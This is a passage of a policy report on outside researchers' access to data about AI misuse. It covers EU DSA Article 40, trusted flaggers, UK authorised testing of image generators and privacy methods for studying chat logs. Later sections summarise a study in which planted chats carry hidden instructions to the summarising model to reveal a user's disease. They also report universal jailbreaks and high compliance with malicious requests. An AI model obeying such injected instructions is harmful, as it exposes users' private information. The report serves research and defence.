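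Their experience is more encouraging for misuse research than the refusal suggests. Their list of failed conditions omits only disclosure of funding and relevance to systemic risk, so the regulator was presumably satisfied on both. The team had also asked for user-reported content and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines, which resemble the enforcement records a fraud researcher would want. None of the reasons they give for the refusal is that researchers cannot have such material. But this was only one application, and two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot scheme on the procedure. A criminologist without that experience or the help of a legal department would probably find it harder.

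### AI tools inside other services

Article 40 can also cover a generative tool because it is part of a service that the Commission has designated for other reasons. One such service is Google Search, which now shows AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above many of its results. The company must consider the risks of such a tool when it assesses the whole service, and researchers can apply for data about the tool.

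AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems, tried this in the first week of the new rules. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI summary, as it explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* Only Google can answer that. Outsiders can collect the summaries themselves. Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view*, for example, covers tens of thousands of them from Google and Bing in Switzerland. But the text of a summary does not show what the reader did next.

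Vermeulen and Lemoine were almost certainly mistaken when they wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was "already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" for this investigation. AlgorithmWatch's press release of 30 October 2025 describes only a request it had sent to the German coordinator for assessment. Weller's statement that coordinators had approved no applications came twelve days after their article.

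On 17 February 2024, when Article 40(4) was supposed to take effect, the group had first applied for data on how people used chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The procedure did not work without the delegated act, which took another 20 months, long after the elections were over. A legal right that takes this long to use is poorly suited to studying misuse, because offenders change their methods much faster.

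Grok, the chatbot built into X, raises a similar issue to AI Overviews, but some of its answers are public. Anyone can read Grok's replies to posts on X, so a researcher studying how often people got it to make sexual images of real women could start with a request for public data under Article 40(12). She would need Article 40(4) for private conversations with Grok on X and for X's records of the requests it blocked. She would also have to argue that Grok is part of X's service or a related system. She probably couldn't get records from Grok's own app, because people who use that app aren't using X.

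A researcher applying for data about any of these tools can't see what the company stores, so companies must publish catalogues of their data. Each catalogue should cover the risks that the company has identified in its own assessments. If OpenAI's first assessment discusses fraud, for example, its catalogue should list data on fraud. Researchers can also request data that isn't in a catalogue, but they have to know or guess that it exists. Weller called the catalogues published so far underdeveloped and highly superficial.

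### Enforcement against companies

The coordinators decide on applications, but the Commission is responsible for making the companies comply. So far it has acted only over access to public data. It has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok that include suspected failures to give researchers this access. In June 2025 it accepted commitments from AliExpress and made them binding. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok were in breach.

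The case against X has gone furthest. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2024. In December 2025 it ruled that X had broken the DSA, its first such decision against any company, and fined X €120 million, a sum reported in Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. Part of the fine was for withholding data from researchers, and the rest was for other breaches. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee later released the decision and attacked it as secret censorship. Researchers can use it to see how the Commission interprets Article 40.

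The fine is evidence that the Commission will punish a large American company partly over access to data, even at some political cost. It is weaker evidence that researchers will get data in time to use it, because 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the decision. AlgorithmWatch complained in October 2025 that enforcement was too weak and that it had waited months for action against X.

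Nobody knows yet how a company will respond to a reasoned request for non-public data, or how the Commission will react if the company refuses. The Irish regulator had not issued such a request by about June 2026, according to Matheson, which expects court cases to follow quickly once it does. OpenAI may well be among the first companies to test the law's limits, since lawmakers did not have chatbots in mind and the scope of OpenAI's designation is still open to argument.

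### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU deals with access to AI models under a different law, the AI Act. The act's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose models provides for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access for testing those models.

An evaluator with that kind of access could test whether a new OpenAI model would write a romance scam, but could not find out whether anyone had asked it to. A vetted researcher under the DSA might learn how many people had asked, but Article 40 gives her no right to a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Having both would be useful because she could test the next model before its release with prompts that real scammers had used. Under the Irish regulator's rules, she could not pass those prompts to an evaluator outside her team, so she would have to include the tests in her original application and get access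 to the unreleased model separately.

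## Designated bodies: trusted flaggers, authorised testers and government institutes

Any researcher who meets the conditions can apply for data under Article 40. For the most dangerous material, though, some people would rather rely on a few bodies that a public authority appoints and can dismiss. The argument for this is strongest for images of child sexual abuse. Each extra person who holds such images might leak them, and each viewing can harm the victim again. An authority can check that a handful of bodies have secure computers and vetted staff with access to counselling, but it could hardly do this for every interested university. Permanent bodies also keep their expertise, whereas a research team often breaks up when its grant ends.

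### How trusted flagging works

Under Article 22 of the DSA, online platforms must deal with reports from trusted flaggers before those from ordinary users. A body that wants this status applies to the Digital Services Coordinator in its own country. According to the text of the law published by the Council of the EU, it must show:

- expertise in detecting, identifying and reporting illegal content
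- independence from every provider of online platforms
- that it reports diligently, accurately and objectively

Trusted flagger status covers only the flagger's area of expertise, but it is valid throughout the EU. The platform must decide on each report without undue delay, but is free to reject it.

At least once a year, flaggers must publish the number of reports they made, broken down by company, type of content and what the company did. They must also explain how they stay independent. A platform with evidence that a flagger sent many imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported reports must pass it to the coordinator. If the coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. The coordinator must revoke the status if the flagger no longer meets the conditions, but must first give the flagger a chance to respond.

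By 6 November 2026, coordinators had appointed 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*), nearly twice as many as a year earlier. The flaggers include child protection hotlines, consumer groups, fact-checkers and anti-piracy firms. More than 20 of the bodies listed in spring 2026 on the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* cover scams and fraud. These bodies include the Central Bank of Ireland, Estonia's banking association and Iscte, a university in Lisbon.

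The Commission published draft guidelines on trusted flaggers in May 2026 and had not adopted a final version by mid-November. Under the draft, private companies can become flaggers, but coordinators should look harder at their independence (Brandstätter, 2026, *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says*). The draft also advises against appointing authorities that can order platforms to remove content, because a platform might mistake their reports for orders. The Commission's October proposal to let Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek the status is therefore disputed. Frontex could not issue removal orders itself, but it could ask national authorities to do so. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the Commission to withdraw the plan.

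### What flaggers learn

A trusted flagger's report must identify specific items, such as posts, give the exact location of each and explain why it is illegal. The company must then tell the flagger what it decided. A consumer group that reports 300 scam adverts should therefore learn what happened to all 300, but it does not learn who paid for them, what else the accounts behind them did, or how many similar adverts it missed.

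In practice, flaggers often learn less than this. In late 2025, representatives of seven flagger organisations described their work for *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026). One organisation had spent more than 200 hours getting its status. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses per report, and another platform took ten at a time through a link that expired after an hour. Some platforms asked for more information and then stopped replying.

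One interviewee found fewer than ten of their organisation's reports in the Commission's public database of moderation decisions, although it had sent dozens. Some interviewees suspected that platforms were recording removals as breaches of their own terms rather than as illegal content. Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview the platforms, and their seven volunteers may not be typical of all flaggers. Still, if reports are missing from the database, researchers can't use it to measure what flaggers achieve.

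Flaggers' reports are also a poor sample of illegal content, because each flagger looks where it expects to find something. Two flaggers could better estimate the total amount by comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 300 scam adverts on a platform, another finds 200, and six are on both lists. The first has found 3% of the second's adverts. If the two searched independently, the first has probably found about 3% of all the scam adverts, which would mean there are roughly 10,000. Real flaggers tend to look in similar places, so the true number would probably be higher. Outsiders can't do this calculation from the annual reports, which only have to give totals.

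Some flaggers also hear directly from victims. e-Enfance (2026), a French child protection association and trusted flagger, handled 124,500 requests through its 3018 helpline in 2025. Helpline staff can learn how an offender approached a child and what happened afterwards, which an AI company may never find out. But callers seldom know which model an offender used, if any.

### Whether Article 22 covers ChatGPT

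Article 22 of the DSA applies only to "providers of online platforms". The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the designation doesn't oblige OpenAI to give trusted flaggers priority. However, a service that stores its users' content and makes it available to the public can be an online platform without any designation, although most small companies are exempt from Article 22.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is partly a platform because of its custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can set up for particular tasks and share. If they are right, a trusted flagger could report a public GPT designed to write phishing emails, and OpenAI would have to give the report priority.

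OpenAI seems to accept that at least one of its services is an online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the GPT catalogue, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. It refers to duties on complaints and suspensions that apply only to online platforms, but does not identify which of the five services OpenAI considers to be one. The company includes trusted flaggers' reports in its figures, but the DSA requires all but the smallest hosting services to count such reports, so this is not evidence that OpenAI gives them priority.

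Even the broadest reading of Article 22 would help little with private chats. A fraudster's conversation with ChatGPT is not available to the public, and a flagger who has never seen it cannot say where it is. Another drawback of treating the whole chatbot as a platform is that its provider might gain some protection from liability for the model's answers. Platforms have such protection for what their users post, and Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the label would have implied that a model's answers are other people's content.

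### Voluntary channels

Companies can also give organisations priority even when the law doesn't require it. Trusted flagging began as a voluntary arrangement between platforms and people they chose, according to van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*. A study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, cites the schemes of YouTube, Meta, Snapchat and the French gaming site JeuxVideo.com as examples. Google, which runs YouTube's scheme, and Meta both develop AI models, but all four schemes were set up for services where people publish content.

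OpenAI offers less to outside organisations. Its page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists a form for users to report illegal content and a separate portal for government authorities, but no special route for trusted flaggers. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged that ChatGPT's reporting system fell below basic expectations (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). OpenAI received no orders from EU authorities under the DSA in 2025, either to remove illegal content or to hand over information about users, so the authorities had hardly tested its procedures.

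A voluntary channel could let a fraud charity have scam messages checked against an AI company's records, which Article 22 cannot do. The charity has the messages that victims received, and the company has the conversations in which its model may have written them. Suppose the charity sends the company 500 scam messages, and the company finds close matches for 40 of them. Its model then probably helped write at least 8% of the messages. The true share could be much higher, since scammers edit and translate what a model gives them and the company may have deleted older chats. The charity would need only the number of matches, not the conversations themselves, but it would have to trust the company to search properly.

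### Tests that produce abuse imagery

Researchers can lawfully keep the scam scripts they produce when testing a chatbot for fraud, but testing an image generator for child abuse imagery may produce an illegal image. The risk of prosecution has kept even AI developers in Britain from running such tests, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025). The UK government says developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

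The best-known British figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed. It is one of the few organisations with permission to search for such material. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the IWF removed 426 AI-generated items between January and October 2025. The amount of AI-generated material it recorded had doubled in a year.

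The increase is worrying, but part of it may come from more searching or better recognition of AI images, as with other counts of reported harm. The count also leaves out images that offenders never shared, and it does not show which models produced the images, which someone trying to improve a safeguard would need to know.

In November 2025 the government proposed letting "authorised testers" check whether AI models can produce this material. Its Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrower power for ministers to authorise tests for investigating abuse-image generators. The government replaced this with a power to make regulations that give authorised people a defence against prosecution. The new power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

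Ministers would decide who can test. The government had technology companies and child safety charities in mind, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gives the IWF as an example. An authorised tester might therefore be the company that built the model, in which case there would be no outside check. Academics were not among the examples, though a university could presumably ask for authorisation.

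The planned safeguards include a group of experts in AI and child safety to oversee the work. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the group would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images, and support researchers who might find the work distressing.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers must make the regulations and approve testers before anyone is authorised to test. A tester can't rely on the new defence until the regulations are in place and name that tester. The Act is also coming into force in stages, and only certain provisions took effect in the first round on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

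The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool "made or adapted" to create abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August. There are defences for the security services, for work on behalf of the regulator Ofcom, and for people acting to prevent or investigate crime. A criminologist who kept such a tool for study might qualify for the last defence, but she would have to prove it after being charged, so official authorisation in advance would be much safer.

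As the government has explained the law, the testing scheme gives approved testers a defence against prosecution. That defence doesn't oblige a company to hand over an unreleased model or stop it from closing a tester's account, so MLex seems to have overstated the scheme when it described it as giving testers the power to inspect AI models. The scheme would be most useful for models that anyone can download, because a tester can run them without the developer's permission.

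Tests also cannot ensure that a model is incapable of producing abuse images, though the scheme's supporters may expect them to. If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and the model produces no such images, the true success rate for such attempts could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Offenders who made a million similar attempts could then get up to 3,000 images. Determined offenders would also try approaches that the tester had not considered. Tests can still find weaknesses and show whether a repair worked against the same attempts, which is much better than the present position, where developers can hardly test at all.

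### Government institutes

Governments also employ their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the fraud tests on chatbots. Its counterpart in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

These institutes can test safeguards against harms that few universities could study safely, such as biological weapons. They can employ people with security clearance, and some developers let them examine models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements avoid much of the delay researchers have faced under Article 40, but companies can refuse to make them.

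The institutes' findings suggest that safeguards have improved but remain breakable. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though some newer safeguards took its experts far longer to defeat. In September 2025, CAISI reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it used for comparison. Like other model tests, these do not measure how many offenders attempt such attacks.

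### Results that outsiders cannot check

The main objection to designated bodies is that other researchers can't check their work. If an authorised tester announces that an image generator is safe, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the tests were weak. They can't repeat the tests without risking prosecution, and the tester can't show them the images. A mistake could go unnoticed for years because only a small group is able to spot it.

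Designated bodies could meet part of this objection without sharing anything dangerous. They could publish which version of a model they tested, how many attempts they made, how they judged the results, how often the safeguards failed and how long the developer took to respond. Trusted flaggers already have to publish annual figures, and British ministers could make a similar duty a condition of authorisation.

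A second authorised body could also test the same version with its own prompts. Suppose the first body gets no illegal images in 1,000 attempts and the second gets 30. Outsiders would know that the first result was not enough to call the model safe, even without seeing the prompts or images. This works only if the authority appoints more than one body with the necessary skills and the two don't share their prompts beforehand.

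Where the material is less dangerous, outsiders can do much of the checking. CAISI has an obvious interest in whether American models look better than Chinese ones, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so sceptics can run their own tests. They can also try fraud prompts on public chatbots and compare the answers with the AI Security Institute's results, if the companies don't suspend their accounts. A scam script does little harm in a researcher's files, so there is no good reason to limit fraud testing to a few official bodies.

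## Can conversation records be studied without exposing users?

The conversations that chatbot companies store are full of users' secrets, unlike a scam script that a chatbot writes for a tester. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes, and paste in their employers' documents. Few expect a researcher to read any of it. Harm can occur even if no names are revealed. In *CanaryBench*, a test of how published summaries of chats leak private information, Mehta (2026) warns that people may stop asking chatbots about domestic violence or addiction if they fear that their questions will end up in a report.

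But the companies already analyse these conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the tool now called Anthropic Insights, describes how Claude summarises chats in bulk and how a few authorised employees can read those flagged for breaking the rules. Victims of misuse have interests too. A woman who lost her savings to a romance scammer would probably want someone to find out how he did it. Her own messages may also be in the records without her consent, because a scammer who wants help with a reply will paste in what she wrote.

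A company's own analysis of its users' chats is a weak reason to let outsiders read them too, because each additional reader could leak them. The interests of people harmed by misuse are a better reason, but they justify only as much exposure as the research needs. How much that is depends largely on what researchers can learn without seeing who said what.

### Four safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What the researcher gets | What can still go wrong | What it costs a study of misuse |
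|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Transcripts without names, addresses or phone numbers | The story itself may identify someone | The details that link one scam to another |
| Secure room | Full transcripts on a closed system | The researcher reads private chats | Time, and results that others can't easily check |
| Aggregate-only answers | Counts and descriptions of groups | Descriptions and small groups can leak | Rare misuse disappears |
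| Remote queries | The output of code that the data owner has approved | A careless query may return private text | The owner can refuse, and the researcher can't browse |

**Removing identifiers.** *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) draws on 686,722 conversations from 54,841 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Filters removed names, contact details and addresses. An irreversible code replaced each user's ID, so the researchers could tell that two chats came from the same person without knowing who it was. They also dropped countries with fewer than 50 users. Someone who writes about running the only veterinary practice on a small island can still be identified from that detail, so the study's claim that the codes prevent re-identification is too strong.

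Software also misses many identifying details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) gave 100 invented medical chats to a local copy of Anthropic's tool. A small Claude model, told to leave out identifying information, still included the patient's gender in 53% of its summaries, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. The instructions mentioned names, places and phone numbers, so the model may have followed them exactly. But someone who knows the patient may need only an age, a gender and a symptom to recognise him.

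Better filters for personal information would make fraud harder to study. A phone or bank account number in a scam message often connects it to a victim's complaint or to another scammer's account, and software that deletes every number would remove that connection.

A secure room, either physical or a closed computer system like the one an EU regulator may require, keeps those details in the records and lets the criminologist check flagged conversations herself, but she still reads private chats. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists secure facilities among the arrangements that are hard to scale, along with long legal agreements and tight limits on the questions researchers may ask.

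**Remote queries.** Beers and Toner prefer software from OpenMined, a non-profit, which lets researchers query data without receiving a copy. In 2023 outside researchers used it to study Dailymotion, a French video platform. Dailymotion put a table on a secure server that listed each video's title, tags and how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. The researchers wrote their code on mock data and sent it to Dailymotion with an explanation of what it would do. The company reviewed the code and ran it. Without seeing the real table, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

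A second trial involved Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). It used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that issues certificates proving which code it has run. The institute supplied biology questions that Anthropic couldn't see, Anthropic supplied a model that the institute couldn't copy, and both had to approve the code. After setup, the test took under two hours. The model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and the questions were already public, so the trial put no real secrets at risk. Beers and Toner say that running the largest models this way would take significant engineering work.

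An enclave could also let a fraud charity compare victims' scam messages with a company's records without either side reading the other's material. The certificate would prove that the search ran as agreed, but not that the company had loaded all its conversations. OpenMined's plans include checks against companies that delete records.

Beers and Toner conclude that privacy is no longer a conclusive excuse for companies to refuse access, but their cases don't quite support that for chat records. A table of video tags is much easier to query safely than a million free-form conversations, because researchers often don't know what to look for in conversations until they have read some. In every OpenMined deployment up to the time Beers and Toner wrote, the data's owner could also refuse any question, which is why they want a law to require cooperation with important research.

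### How aggregation hides rare misuse

Aggregates work well for studying common activities. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI*, by Handa and colleagues (2025), compared results from Claude conversations with results from clusters of those conversations, and found them similar for questions such as which occupations use Claude most. Outsiders can also reuse published aggregates. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) searched the topic labels in a public dataset covering a million Claude conversations for words such as "virus" and "genom", and estimated that 0.85% of requests concerned the biology of pathogens. That figure can help a company estimate how many people a strict filter would inconvenience, but it doesn't measure how many of them meant harm, because a student revising for an exam and someone planning to poison people would fall under the same label.

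Misuse is usually much rarer. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular kind of scam. A sample of 250,000 conversations, the size each team had in Anthropic's pilot, would be expected to contain 25 of them. If the company hides every group smaller than 100, the researcher can't tell whether there were 25 cases or none.

A minimum of 100 users per published result is realistic. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT conversations publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Anthropic applied a minimum in its pilot but has not published the number. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), an earlier study of Claude's users, gives its thresholds. A predefined category, such as a country, needed at least 15 conversations and five accounts. A cluster that the software formed from free-form descriptions needed at least 500 conversations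 and 250 accounts.

| Minimum group size | Rarest activity visible in 250,000 conversations | Sample needed to show an activity found in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 conversations | About 1 in 16,700 | 150,000 |
| 100 conversations | 1 in 2,500 | 1 million |
| 500 conversations | 1 in 500 | 5 million |

Given these figures, the researcher should define her category in advance, because 25 cases would pass the lower threshold. But the count could still be wrong. With the error rates assumed earlier for Insights, the classifier would catch 20 of the 25 cases and wrongly flag about 250 others.

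The minimum number of accounts may hide more misuse than the minimum number of conversations, because organised misuse often comes from a few busy users, unlike ordinary activities, which are spread across many. A gang with ten accounts could hold 1,000 scam conversations and still stay hidden under a rule that requires 250 accounts. The Economic Index sample also left out conversations flagged as possible violations, so some misuse was excluded before any threshold applied.

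A small test by Mehta suggests that hiding small groups of conversations to protect users would barely affect research on typical use but could remove everything that a researcher of unusual use wants to study. The test used 3,000 invented conversations, some containing planted strings such as fake email addresses, and a deliberately careless program that summarised each group of conversations by quoting from it. The program leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 groups that contained one. Mehta then removed anything that looked like an identifier and hid groups of fewer than 25, and the leaks stopped. That isn't surprising, because the filter was written to match the kinds of strings that had been planted. The number of published groups fell by 41%, from 54 to 32, but the number of planted strings in the conversations those groups covered fell by only 7%. If the strings were spread evenly,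 the minimum group size hid two-fifths of the topics but hardly any of the conversations.

Anthropic's practice is the best evidence that aggregating conversations conflicts with studying misuse. Tamkin and colleagues write that when the company's safety staff use the tool to look for abuse, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. This helped the staff find a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues also say the tool is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

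A larger sample would help, and the computing would be fairly cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so five million would have cost about $2,400 at 2024 prices. The staff time for reviewing the results would cost far more. A larger sample is also more likely to include any particular person's conversations.

### Leaks from summaries

Aggregates lose this detail but are supposed to protect users. Annamalai and colleagues tested that protection by attacking their local copy of Anthropic's tool.

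Suppose an attacker knows a man's age, gender and one of his symptoms, and wants to learn what disease he has. The attacker writes chats that mention the same details, so that the software will group them with the man's own chat. Each planted chat also contains hidden instructions for the model that describes the group, telling it to include the man's disease. If the tool protects users by publishing descriptions only of groups with at least 50 chats, the attacker plants 49. When the man's chat joins them, the group reaches 50 and the tool publishes its description, which shows the attacker that the man's chat is in the group. When it doesn't, the tool drops the group because it is too small.

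The attack revealed the disease in 34% of cases when Claude models ran the tool and the data included about 1,000 other chats. That rose to 39% when the attacker used another language model to interpret the results. Guessing from age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time. A more cautious version of the attack gave answers for only 17 of the 100 targets, but all were correct. Across four families of models, the tool's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them its top score.

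The attack gets much harder as the data grows. With 100,000 chats, the cautious version worked on only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats, and the chats would also have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance. They also built a version that hides the disease in a request for a paper about its link with covid-19, which a human reviewer could easily pass.

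The two weeks of testing at Imperial College London don't settle the question, because Anthropic's rules assumed an attacker who works only from published results. The testers had $1,000 of Claude credits and everything Anthropic planned to publish. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since it identified no person or small group.

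Random sampling is probably the strongest defence. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the study, and the target's chat still has only a 0.1% chance of being included. The danger to any one user is therefore small in an occasional study of 250,000 conversations. It would grow if the company sampled more heavily, as studying rare misuse requires. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies, which would make leaks less likely but also hide more misuse.

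### Differential privacy

A table can reveal small counts that a threshold was meant to hide. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the company suppresses the third category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It gives a precise guarantee about two versions of the data, x and x′, that differ by one conversation. For any set of possible results E, a method M must satisfy

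Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often zero. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, then e^ε is about 1.11, so including a person's conversation can make any result at most 11% more likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing about whether that conversation was included.

For a simple count, the usual method is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. One conversation can change a count by at most one, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. Its standard deviation is then √2/ε, or about 14 when ε = 0.1.

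| ε | Most that one conversation can multiply the chance of a result | Standard deviation of the noise | Range of 95% of answers when the true count is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14.1 | −5 to 55 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 19 to 31 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 | 22 to 28 |

With the strongest protection in the table, the researcher can't rule out that there were no scams. The same noise would barely affect a count of web development conversations, since the sample would contain about 26,000 of them. With ε at 1, the noise hardly matters even for scams, because the number of scam conversations in the sample already varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about five.

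One count at ε = 1 would therefore suit her well, but she will probably have more than one question. The values of ε add up across questions, so if she splits a total limit of 1 evenly among ten questions, each gets 0.1 and the noise on every answer is back to 14.

The guarantee above protects a single conversation, but a person may have hundreds. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that protecting a whole user requires limiting how much each user contributes and keeping a running total of the privacy lost at each stage of the analysis. If the limit is 20 conversations, the noise has to be 20 times larger, with a standard deviation of 28 even at ε = 1. The researcher can avoid this by counting accounts instead of conversations, since each account changes the total by at most one. She would learn how many accounts had asked for scam scripts,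 but not how many scripts they requested.

Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system similar to Anthropic's to protect them. The software groups conversations with a noisy method, chooses keywords for each group using noisy counts, and has a language model write the description from the keywords alone. As the researchers strengthened the protection, the share of topics the system captured fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. They could not tell which topics had vanished, though small ones seem the most likely. The weakest setting had an ε of 10 for the grouping step, which allows one conversation to make a result about 22,000 times more likely, so its formal guarantee was close to worthless.

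Even weak noise can stop a real attack. When Annamalai and colleagues tried theirs on Urania with an ε of 25, the attack's answers with Claude models were right 48% of the time, down from 100%. For misuse research, the most promising design is probably to fix a few yes-or-no questions in advance and add noise to the counts. This wouldn't produce the open-ended descriptions that might reveal a new kind of scam.

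### What data-protection law demands

In the EU, a researcher's legal duties depend on whether the data is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only information about people who can be identified. Draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set three tests for anonymity. The data must not single out one person, match information about that person held elsewhere, or support a specific conclusion about an individual. Anthropic uses these tests for the results it releases.

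Counts and cluster descriptions may pass these tests, but transcripts seldom will, even when names are replaced with codes. Vetted researchers who obtain ChatGPT conversations under the Digital Services Act, and their universities, will therefore normally have to comply with the GDPR in full.

She must state a legal basis in her application, and it is unlikely to be consent because asking a million users would be impractical. A public university would more likely rely on its task of doing research in the public interest. Using information about health, religion, politics or sex life needs a further justification, which EU or national law can provide for scientific research with suitable safeguards. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about criminal offences, which may include a chat in which someone plans a fraud. National laws differ on both points, so a German and an Irish criminologist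 might face different conditions for the same study.

Besides assessing the risks to users, the researcher must collect no more data than she needs, keep it secure, and delete or anonymize it when she no longer needs it in identifiable form. She may not have to notify every user if that would take disproportionate effort, but she would then have to protect them in other ways, such as publishing a notice about the study.

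The researcher must collect no more data than necessary. This doesn't rule out a large sample if she can show that studying rare misuse requires one, but it gives her another reason to read only the conversations that a classifier flags.

### Donated chats and public collections

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by using conversations that people have agreed to share. WildChat offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their chats collected and published. Anyone can read these chats, so the teams in Anthropic's pilot could test their questions on them.

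Consent did not make the collection harmless. According to Annamalai and colleagues, WildChat originally contained several sensitive chats that are no longer in the dataset. Deleting chats from the dataset doesn't remove them from copies people have already downloaded. Users also can't consent for other people, such as a friend whose message about her divorce they paste into a chat.

These collections have shown more about the kinds of bad requests people make than about how common crime is. WildChat's creators found a wide variety of toxic requests. But software that detects toxic language is likely to miss romance scams, as three moderation filters did when Gressel and colleagues tested them. According to Tamkin and colleagues, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where people compare models, contains more conversations that deliberately test what models will do, so some of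 its apparent offenders are probably curious visitors or researchers.

Offenders have reasons not to take part. A chat log may be evidence against them, and a research panel's small payment is worth little to someone who makes a living from fraud. Those who do take part can delete the worst conversations first. If one conversation in 10,000 involved a scam and scammers were a tenth as likely as others to share theirs, a collection of a million would contain about ten. Researchers can often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they don't know how reluctant scammers are to share, and ten conversations would be too few to describe scammers anyway.

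Victims are much better donors. They often want someone to investigate, and they can hand over a whole exchange, including the parts the scammer wrote without a chatbot. A charity could collect thousands of these exchanges without an AI company's help. It would need the company's records only to find out which messages a chatbot had written.

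## How access can be gamed by companies, applicants and flaggers

Gaming an access scheme means following its rules while defeating its purpose. A company can provide a dataset that leaves out the cases a researcher wanted, and a fraudster can apply for a less restricted model by posing as a criminologist. Outsiders often can't tell a company's gaming from an honest mistake, because both leave the same gaps in the records. Most of the evidence comes from social media companies, which have had to share public data with researchers under the DSA since 2023. OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT don't begin until January 2027.

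### Narrow definitions of data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and companies have tried to define it themselves. Annabell examined ten responses, covering 15 of the 25 designated services, to the 2024 consultation on the delegated act. Booking.com and Amazon argued that researchers should get only quantitative raw datasets. X objected to giving them any raw data. Meta said companies should not have to create new data, for example by building software to log something they don't already record.

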